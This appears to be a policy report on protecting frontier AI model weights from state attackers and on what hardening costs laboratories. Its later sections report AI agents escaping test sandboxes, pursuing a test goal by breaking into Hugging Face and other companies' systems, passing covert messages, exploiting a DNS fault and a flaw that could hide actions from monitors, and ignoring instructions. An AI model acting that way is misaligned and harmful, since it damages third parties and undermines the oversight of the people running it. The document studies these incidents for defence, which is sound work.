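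NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It warns of state-sponsored attackers and of nation-states that tamper with hardware before delivery. It also treats autonomous AI agents as possible insider threats, since they have access to the systems they work on. Its recommendations include checking all requests, even those from inside the network, and requiring human approval for critical actions.

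The draft would not settle the research network's case. It says that data centres sometimes need air gaps and that some high-security sites can limit how fast data leaves, but it gives no rule for deciding when such protection is worth the lost output. Its recommendations cover the computing systems and leave buildings, staff and the supply chain, any of which a state could use to get in, to a separate project. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres still lack established security standards.

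Voluntary guidance can become compulsory through government contracts. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that SP 800-53 now binds many federal contractors, and expects that contracts may also include the final version of SP 800-239. A laboratory that sells to the government may therefore have to meet a federal standard before any law requires it. NIST accepted comments on the draft of SP 800-239 until 25 September 2026.

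### Passing the audit and losing the weights

One objection to fixed lists of controls is that they reward compliance instead of protection. An auditor can easily check whether a second person approves every export of model weights, but it is much harder to check whether that person reads the requests. If 200 arrive each day and a refusal brings complaints, the approver may accept all of them. The laboratory still passes the audit, but the control delays work without stopping a thief. A patient attacker also needs only one gap, so a laboratory that meets 261 of 262 controls may be much less safe than its score suggests.

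A list of controls can also be written for a different kind of organisation from the one using it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined widely used standards, including SP 800-53, and concluded that none was designed for AI training. For example, engineers save checkpoints during a long training run so they can restart it after a fault. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but the standards do not protect it well enough. Some monitoring tools that work in an office may not be able to handle the volume of data inside a training cluster. A laboratory that follows these standards could spend heavily on unsuitable controls and have less time and money for the ones it needs.

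Supporters of lists of controls can reply that the alternative is often worse. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, without a suitable standard, developers either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or invent their own controls, which outsiders have no consistent way to assess. It therefore recommends adapting SP 800-53 to AI, as RAND has done for SL3. A list also helps security staff in arguments about disruption, because a manager who wants an exception has to ask for one openly. Under a vague duty to be reasonable, the manager can just say that the measure is too much trouble.

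Other dangerous industries have used compulsory standards for decades. RAND studied how regulators enforce security rules in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four elements, including leadership, that such systems need to improve security as well as compliance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests protection directly. It defines the attackers that a power plant must be able to repel, and at least once every three years it has a mock attack force try to get past the guards, so a plant can fail even if its paperwork is perfect.

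AI regulators could similarly hire a team to try to copy a harmless file stored with the same protection as the weights. They could also let a laboratory replace a listed control if it proves that the replacement works at least as well, as HSE does with good practice. That would reduce disruption, because a laboratory could drop a control that slowed its researchers but didn't stop the test team.

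Such tests are better at revealing weak security than at proving strong security. A team of ten with three months and a legal contract cannot bribe an engineer's family, tamper with a shipment of chips or spend years placing an employee. If the team gets the file, the laboratory's defences would almost certainly fail against a state. If it does not, the laboratory still can't be sure that they would hold, and it will have to rely largely on expert judgement for its controls against bribery, tampering and planted staff.

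## What protecting model weights from states would demand of AI research

The draft SL5 standard would move an AI laboratory's most sensitive research into windowless rooms, on a network with no outside connection. No new program could access the model weights until someone had tested and signed it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that started in March 2025 and now has about 100 technical specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. They thank senior security managers at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the contents.

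Version 0.1, from March 2026, sets out 43 controls that a laboratory must plan years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force intends to add many ordinary controls later, so a laboratory that met all 43 would still fall short of SL5, and its staff would eventually face more disruption than the draft describes.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own research. They expect it to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so the public cannot reach anything on the SL5 network. The rules cover only models above a capability threshold that the laboratory sets itself. It could keep selling weaker models from ordinary data centres, so the threshold largely determines how much of its business the rules disrupt.

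### A network inside a network

An air gap around the whole research network blocks attacks over the internet, but it also cuts researchers off from the websites, code libraries and cloud services they use all day. The network can still connect several buildings, including a city office, if each one meets the same physical rules. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a back door in one device does not expose the traffic. Engineers could therefore stay in San Francisco while the chips are in a desert. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, said in her 2025 talk *Security* that frontier engineers do not want to move to remote data centres.

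The systems that use the weights directly sit inside the research network in weight enclaves, each confined to one building. These systems train the model, fine-tune it, run it and let researchers study its internal workings. An intruder who gets onto the research network still has to cross another boundary to reach the weights.

Enclaves contain as little software as possible, because any program could give an attacker a way in. IFP, an American think tank, notes that leading laboratories can have up to billions of lines of code. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 years of full-time work to check a billion lines. Checking an enclave with a million lines would take one person two and a half years, and a small team could do it in months.

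An enclave runs only code that has passed its tests and carries a digital signature. This stops an intruder or a dishonest engineer from running a small program that copies the weights. The draft also bans interactive coding in an enclave, in which a researcher types a few lines, sees the result and adjusts them. Much research is done this way. A researcher might normally try 30 small changes a day, but if testing and signing take an hour and each change depends on the last result, she can try only eight. The ban is hardest on people who study a model's internals, often to find out whether it is safe, because they can't do their work without the weights.

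Even with signatures, an attacker who controls the computer around the chip might leak the weights by chaining together approved operations that are each harmless by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or that engineers could combine several operations into one block and check it as a whole. It is not yet known whether either defence would be practical for ordinary training.

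The rules are looser on the rest of the SL5 network, where AI models can write and run their own experiments without full human review, in confined machines with few privileges. A laboratory that can do most of its research there will lose much less time than one whose work constantly needs the weights.

### How slowly a terabyte should leave

If the other defences fail, the draft relies on a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if the security team never notices the theft. The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes about 13 minutes to leave at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at one megabit (an eighth of a megabyte) a second. The last column of the table assumes six bytes per English word.

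| Limit on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte to leave | Text that could leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 200 million words |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2 million words |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 20,000 words |

A thief would probably need longer than 93 days, because ordinary traffic shares the connection. Using only a tenth of the connection's capacity to avoid detection would take about two and a half years. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression shortens such times, so a laboratory should base its limit on the compressed file size.

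A limit on outbound bandwidth works only if the weights are far larger than anything the enclave has to send out. A thousand copies of a model, each writing 20 words a second, would fill a one-megabit connection. Fifty thousand copies would need 50 megabits a second, and at that speed an attacker could extract a terabyte in less than two days. Keeping the limit low therefore becomes harder as a laboratory automates more of its research.

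Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to save bandwidth. The enclave could delete the model's private reasoning and send out only its answers. If reasoning made up nine tenths of the text, the 50,000 copies would need only five megabits a second, and sending out a terabyte at that rate would take more than 18 days. The model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside the enclave would carry out. The draft does not yet give a figure for the bandwidth limit, which depends on the size of the model and the attacker the laboratory expects.

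Training one model across several sites becomes much harder. The sites must keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model itself. In ordinary training they do this after every step, which may take only seconds. With terabyte-sized updates and a limit of one megabit per second, they could do it about four times a year.

Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers one terabyte a day moves data about 93 times as fast as the one-megabit connection, but if a training step takes ten seconds, each site completes 8,640 steps between deliveries without updates from the others, and their copies of the model diverge. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily deliveries might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Otherwise the laboratory would have to fit the whole training run into one building,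 which limits how many chips it can use. A state could also try to steal the drives in transit, so they need guards as well as encryption.

It is unclear whether this restriction is necessary. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether encryption can make long-distance connections safe enough against states, and say that new evidence could change their requirements.

### Rooms without windows

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, from which an eavesdropper can sometimes recover data. The draft therefore puts all equipment on the SL5 network, including researchers' workstations, in "Red Zones" that follow the US government's building rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, shielded against radio signals and insulated against sound. Racks that process the weights get their own shielding, which reduces the power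 of signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

Red Zones may not have windows unless a safety code requires them. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls. These rules block eavesdropping, but a researcher can no longer share her screen on a video call with a colleague in another city.

Anyone below the highest of five vetting levels needs a continuous escort from that level inside a Red Zone, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Because the whole SL5 network sits in Red Zones, the escort rule affects far more people than the few who handle weights. If 200 researchers lack the top clearance and one escort can watch five of them, the laboratory needs 40 escorts whenever they are all at work. The alternative is to vet nearly everyone to the level meant for custodians of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost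 of either option.

Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights, so that a state cannot steal them by recruiting one employee. If 20 people can give approval and a state has a 2% chance of recruiting each, it has a 33% chance of recruiting at least one and a 6% chance of recruiting at least two. The rule helps less if the first recruit can find a second. The laboratory can strengthen it by rotating the pairs, so that two recruits seldom share a shift. However, urgent repairs have to wait until a second person is available.

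### Checking staff, chips and data

Vetting is meant to catch people whom a state has planted or could recruit. Staff fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews them and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People with more access must also report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and, at the top level, accept restrictions after they leave.

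A private company can vet staff using only the records it can legally obtain, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors them. Thiergart and colleagues are therefore unsure whether private vetting can be enough for SL5 without government help. Copying the government's clearance system would cause other problems. In *Security*, Thiergart said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many technical staff in possibly critical positions are not US citizens. A laboratory that hired only citizens would therefore lose people it could not replace.

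Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass all the other defences. Under the draft, laboratories would test a sample of their AI chips before accepting them, and inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. Suppliers would have to pass the same security requirements on to their subcontractors. Each check delays new equipment and leaves fewer suppliers to choose from.

The draft also requires chips that can lock the surrounding computer out of their memory, so that an intruder who controls the computer still cannot read the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor for this protection, and commercial designs do not aim to withstand physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, goes further and proposes developing a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that does not yet exist and would store the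 weights and do all the computing with them.

Data from outside can also carry an attack, such as text written to corrupt a model that trains on it. Under the draft, all outside data stays in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand documents in a training set of a billion, reviewers would have a million documents to check. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 40 people a year, although the draft allows reviewers to check only a sample. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers. For now, this measure would delay research without giving reliable protection against a state.

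### A data centre that only runs finished models

A facility that does less is easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities that run trained models (inference) but leave training to other sites. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. Questions could come in through one diode and answers leave through another, so no single connection would let an intruder both send commands and collect data. For the most critical parts, the design uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. Such proofs are far easier for small, simple systems, so the design includes only the features it needs.

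The centre is much less useful than an ordinary data centre because its connectivity is limited, its software is fixed and few people can enter. A laboratory could not install a faster way of running the model as soon as its engineers invented it, or let researchers experiment with changes to the model. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they are unsuitable for most other uses.

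*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) makes similar choices to protect an AI data centre against a state: fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries, minimal staff on site and a service that may be slow or intermittent. An intelligence analyst who can wait a day for a report could use such a centre, but a company answering customers' questions could not. Comer and Young removed unnecessary steps and features before designing the defences, and they argue that adding controls to a general-purpose centre has limited potential.

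RAND claims that secure inference data centres can be built today with proven technologies. It was more pessimistic in 2024, but it was then judging models that interact with the internet, which are harder to secure than a centre with fixed software and few connections. However, RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim rests on technology that works in other systems and not yet on a finished centre.

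### Ideas are harder to lock up than files

A bandwidth limit does almost nothing to protect a small secret. Ten kilobytes of notes would pass through a one-megabit connection in less than a tenth of a second, and a researcher can carry an idea out of the building in her head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term algorithmic insights for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable insights are also the simplest. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak in a conversation at a party.

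Using a stolen research insight takes chips, data and engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one. A state with plenty of these resources may therefore want the insight more. But an insight loses its value when somebody else discovers it, sometimes within weeks. A laboratory should estimate how long an idea would stay secret anyway before it restricts its researchers to protect it.

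A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but researchers have to discuss insights, write them into code and build on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights completely would be extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Their experts worried most about spies who recruit, deceive or eavesdrop on staff, and about staff who disclose something by accident. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which divides researchers into groups that each know only their own part of the work. The table shows how the top three of RAND's five security levels for insights would restrict researchers.

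| What changes | Level 3: criminals and insiders | Level 4: standard state operations | Level 5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Only on the laboratory's devices | Only from approved fixed locations | None on protected ideas |
| Sharing within the laboratory | Only with people on a group's access list | Encryption also separates each group's data | Nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive groups |
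| Travel | No special rule | Strict rules on travel abroad | Tighter restrictions |
| Private life and publishing | Monitoring and spot checks at work | Staff report relationships, and the laboratory reviews publications | Possibly living quarters on site |

Level 4 also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the laboratory, because they may leak the data they receive. At level 5, the laboratory makes no exceptions to its strict limits, even during outages.

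Dividing research into compartments limits collaboration roughly as much as it limits theft. If a laboratory splits its research into ten equal groups with no shared staff, a planted employee can learn only a tenth of its secrets. But only about a tenth of all possible pairs of ideas will have both ideas in the same group, where a researcher could combine them. The loss may be much smaller, because most pairs are unrelated and managers can keep related work together. They will still miss some useful combinations, since nobody knows in advance which ideas will fit together. Thiergart said in *Security* that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret US programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI developers.

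A laboratory can protect its weights and its insights to different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that aims for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. This avoids the harshest limits on conversation and travel, but a state that fails to steal the model might still steal the methods and train its own.

### What has to exist before the decision

The SL5 Task Force does not ask laboratories to work under these rules now. It wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. (SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months.) This keeps the option open while postponing most of the disruption. Six months may be enough to move people and data, but several things have to be in place beforehand:

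- **Buildings.** The laboratory needs sites, Red Zones and enclaves, because it cannot add this kind of construction at short notice.
- **Chips.** Manufacturers need years to develop new security features and must include them before they finalise a chip's design. A laboratory that asks once the chip is on sale is too late.
- **Staff.** Someone has to develop the vetting process, settle the legal questions and clear enough people to run the enclaves and escort others.
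- **Suppliers.** The laboratory has to check its suppliers and write the security requirements into their contracts.

The timetable may still be too slow. According to Thiergart and colleagues, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If that happened early in the year and SL5 became available only at the end of 2029, the model states would most want to steal would lack that protection for nearly two years. The SL5 Task Force itself thinks that, without extra effort, laboratories will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. RAND warned in 2024 that rapid progress would require immediate investment, well beyond what it expected developers to make.

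According to Lisa Thiergart's profile at MATS, a research training programme, her team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* lists the next version of the SL5 standard, guidance on implementing it and cheaper designs among the planned work.

### Can any laboratory reach SL5?

Sceptics can point out that laboratories are far from being able to protect weights from states. A 2025 report, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories could stop a state from stealing weights. It also warned that China could delay the parts needed to repair a damaged centre. In the same year, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, though she had no public data.

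Some of the measures SL5 requires may never work well enough, which is a better reason to doubt that it is attainable than a poor starting point. Nobody knows how to screen data reliably against a skilled attacker, or whether a private company can detect a well-trained spy. A state can also try more than once. If SL5 had an independent 90% chance of stopping each top-priority operation, and states mounted five, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded.

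Supporters can reply that SL5 can be worthwhile without stopping every operation. If it stops 90% of them, a state would need ten attempts on average to succeed. Each attempt may take years, and the weights lose value as newer models overtake them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, personnel and building security. He expects the programme to protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and to give the United States the option of protecting them from the most capable states.

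The two sides may disagree more than the evidence requires, because SL5 is much more plausible for some kinds of work than for others. Technology that mostly exists today seems enough to protect a finished model that runs on fixed software and has few users. It is much less certain that a laboratory could protect a model that thousands of people and AI agents change every day using outside data. The sceptics have the better case about protecting ideas that researchers discuss with each other.

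Experts also disagree about which measures a laboratory needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some specialists in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the cost, while most intelligence specialists thought them essential. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that never became public. They are also used to working in shielded, soundproofed rooms, so they may underestimate how much moving into them would disrupt an AI laboratory.

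### How much slower would research be?

Neither the draft standard nor RAND's report on insights estimates how much output a laboratory would lose under the strictest rules. The burden would be heavy, but a laboratory cannot tell from these documents whether it would lose a tenth of its research or half.

Adding up the delay from each measure would not give a reliable total. If a researcher's code is being tested while her dataset is being screened, two one-hour delays may take only one hour. Delays can also compound, for example when an engineer needs an escort to reach the machine that signs the code and the escort is busy.

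The total loss of output also depends on who does the research. Escorts, travel rules and windowless rooms slow people down but do not affect AI agents, while bandwidth limits and signed code restrict both. As agents take over more experiments, the rules for staff will probably reduce output less and the limits on data will reduce it more. A figure measured with today's research teams could be badly wrong by 2029.

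The task force could use the mock data centres to make a first estimate of how much SL5 rules slow research. It could give similar research tasks to matched teams, have some work under the rules, and compare what each team finishes. A trial of a few weeks would measure delays, but it would miss the candidates who turn down jobs because of the rules and the ideas that are never combined because researchers can't share them.

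## What hardening has cost AI developers so far

OpenAI went through something like an unplanned version of that trial in the summer of 2026. After its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, OpenAI stopped part of its research, moved the rest onto more isolated machines, and published some figures on how its use of computing power changed. The figures are only indirect evidence about protection against states, because OpenAI aimed the measures chiefly at its own models rather than at foreign intelligence services. They are also self-reported, like every other cost figure from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

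### Bandwidth limits and closed projects in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, the third tier of its AI Safety Levels. Anthropic designed the security measures to protect model weights against non-state attackers. It limited outbound bandwidth, required two people to authorise sensitive actions, controlled which software could run on staff computers and set rules for changing its systems.

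In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic said the bandwidth limit would help expose a theft as well as slow it, because security systems can spot and block the unusual traffic. Anthropic expected to tighten the limit over time, until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to finish the theft before someone noticed. To set a limit, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and how, which made attacks easier to detect. Some of the staff time spent on the limit therefore went into better monitoring that Anthropic might have wanted anyway.

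Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) says the newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI reportedly sped up the work after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a rival model in January that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. Staff could discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it, a practice known as "information tenting".

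OpenAI's tenting rules limit what a spy on the staff could learn, but they would not have stopped distillation. *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, in City AM, reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The claim is plausible, but the article names no source.

### A small repair that failed

In 2026, OpenAI tested its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can run code. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access, but models could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents discovered in May that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory and make it send internet requests for them.

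One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know how much the agents were communicating. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. The security team blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, while looking for ways to pass a test. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

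The first repair disrupted little beyond Artifactory itself, but it left a connected service within reach of agents that kept looking for new flaws. It had the same weakness as closing one of several routes to a file. OpenAI had turned off some of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

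### Stopping and restarting research

The second response was much broader. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service that ran code during training. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code. Engineers then checked each workload to decide whether it could resume, much as Los Alamos had restarted its activities in stages.

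| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The container service and tool-using inference in research clusters | Work resumed job by job under new restrictions |
| Two weeks, before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet a higher security standard | Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first |
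| Until 28 August | Its largest reinforcement-learning run | The run restarted, but some smaller runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference with frontier models | Both resumed on 1 October |

Astra, an unreleased model, had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The cost of responding to the break-in therefore cannot be separated from the cost of preparing for Astra.

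OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. It also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

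The delay to the largest run is easier to bound. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date the run restarted, 39 days after the container service went down. The run lost all 39 days if it would otherwise have been under way throughout, and fewer if OpenAI had planned to start it in August.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best data on the disruption. The shutdown on 20 July caused a sharp fall in the computing power used for reinforcement learning, while teams adapted their working methods to the new restrictions. In the week after the Astra rules of 7 August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that fall.

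These percentages imply that, for every 100 chips in use before the new rules in the workloads OpenAI analysed, about 25 were used for Astra-class models and 75 for others. A week later, about 10 were used for Astra-class models and 88 for others. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%, even though Astra-class use fell by more than half.

The 2% understates the loss, because OpenAI presumably considered Astra a better use of those chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, or $33.6 million a week. If 2% of them sit idle for a week, the laboratory wastes about $0.7 million. If another 13% move to work worth half as much, it loses a further $2.2 million, so the idle chips account for only about a quarter of the total loss.

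The comparison also starts from an abnormal period, because most of the computing power used for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. The 59.2% therefore measures a second fall, after hardening had already displaced ordinary research.

But OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. Its computing power and its use of coding agents had both grown, so the number might have been higher without the restrictions. The count also gives a small test on an old model the same weight as an important one on Astra. Hardening is therefore unlikely to have stopped research altogether, but it could still have caused long delays to the work OpenAI cared about most.

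### A fifth more computing power for monitoring

Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the agents escaped. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitors every use of Astra that involves tools.

Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as British safety law does.

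OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, although the figure varies widely between workloads. A laboratory that can't get more chips has to take them from research, so output from the monitored work falls by about a sixth. If a company spent $1 billion a year on such inference, monitoring would cost it another $200 million.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson linked the 20% to internal research, so it does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI also warned that the monitoring it planned for Astra might sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time.

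In return, OpenAI says it now has monitoring that would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI used hindsight from the investigation to make the monitoring better at catching that kind of behaviour, so it may do worse on the next incident.

### The second pause

OpenAI had to stop again about three weeks after it restarted its largest run. By then it had cut frontier models off from the live internet during training and built an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages where they could practise browsing. On 20 September, a model exploited a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses, and got out. It reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. ETV Bharat's *After A String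 Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement on the escape.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending a pause that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports as 11 days long. The two pauses differed slightly in scope, but together they stopped reinforcement learning on OpenAI's newest models for about 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. Staff could do other work in the meantime, so any release delay may have been shorter than 25 days.

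During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack its research environment. It had kept some connections open to services for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking logins. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and the flaws gave them limited access to the internet. They also escaped from virtual machines and passed messages between supposedly separate tasks by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

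The search used a lot of computing power, and OpenAI has reserved more to continue it. Some of the benefit goes to outsiders. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on, and Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions.

METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

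The pause is over, but many of the restrictions remain. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says its training clusters have no connection to the internet and that models need a safety review before each new stage of development. It acknowledges that these requirements slow releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The emergency stop has become a regular step in development, so some of the disruption is now ongoing.

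A physical air gap would go further. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers could stay in a city office, but only if it had shielded rooms and escorts.

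### Anthropic's evaluations and engineers

Anthropic also reported, in a post of 31 August 2026 titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers. It did so after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, the engineers cost about $6.3 million a month. The larger loss is probably what they would otherwise have built, as it was when Microsoft moved engineers to security.

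Anthropic then widened its review and found that Claude models had exploited flaws in real websites and ignored instructions not to submit forms. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies. On 9 October it announced that it had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and abandoned others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

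Abandoning an evaluation may save money, but it causes two losses that don't appear in a budget. Anthropic learns less about how its models behave on the open web, where customers will use them, and outsiders lose a result they could have compared with those of other companies' models.

### Which measures would also hinder a state

OpenAI's agents used many of the methods of a skilled human intruder. They found zero-days, collected credentials, moved from one system to another and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A state that knew of the same flaws might have followed the same path, so closing it helps protect against both AI agents and state attackers.

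OpenAI designed its new network controls to isolate workloads and supporting services, so that breaking into one does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. A foreign hacker would therefore need to exploit more flaws to get in, and still more to get the data out.

Reducing standing privileges, the access rights an account keeps whether or not its owner needs them that day, also helps. If engineers have to request access for each task, a stolen login opens fewer systems and the requests leave a record. But engineers then have to wait for approval, which can tempt staff to share accounts.

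OpenAI said in an August post that it was further controlling access to model weights, though it did not mention encryption there. Encrypting stored weights would make a copied file useless to a state without the key. Encryption gives less protection while the model is running, because the chips need the decrypted weights.

The expensive monitoring system does much less against theft, because it examines a model's reasoning and actions, and a spy can copy the weights without running the model. Better security logs, which OpenAI is also working on, are more likely to reveal that kind of theft. The 20% overhead is the most precise recurring cost OpenAI has published, but it is therefore a poor guide to the cost of keeping a state out.

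Recruited insiders can get around most of the 2026 measures because their jobs give them legitimate access to the isolated network. Reducing their privileges limits what they can reach, but an engineer whose work requires the weights will still have access to them. Anthropic's two-person rule and the staff vetting that OpenAI reportedly tightened in 2025 address this threat more directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also mentions insider-risk programmes.

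Tampered hardware is even harder to stop. OpenAI's agents passed messages through an ordinary processor's cache. A state that altered a chip before delivery could build in a better channel, and neither stricter sandboxes nor an offline copy of the web would remove it. A laboratory hardening against states could do without much of the model monitoring that OpenAI does, but it would have to pay for vetting, escorts and hardware inspection, which OpenAI's figures don't include.

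## How competition changes the calculation

A month of delay costs a laboratory more if its rivals use that month to overtake it. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for about 25 days, and nothing obliged its competitors to stop as well. Situations like this are the basis of an argument that competition leads AI developers to protect their models too weakly. It has four premises:

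- Hardening takes time.
- A developer that loses time loses ground to its rivals.
- Most of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company.
- No developer can make its rivals harden too.

If all four are true, a developer does better by hardening less than it would if it bore all the harm itself.

### What a delay costs

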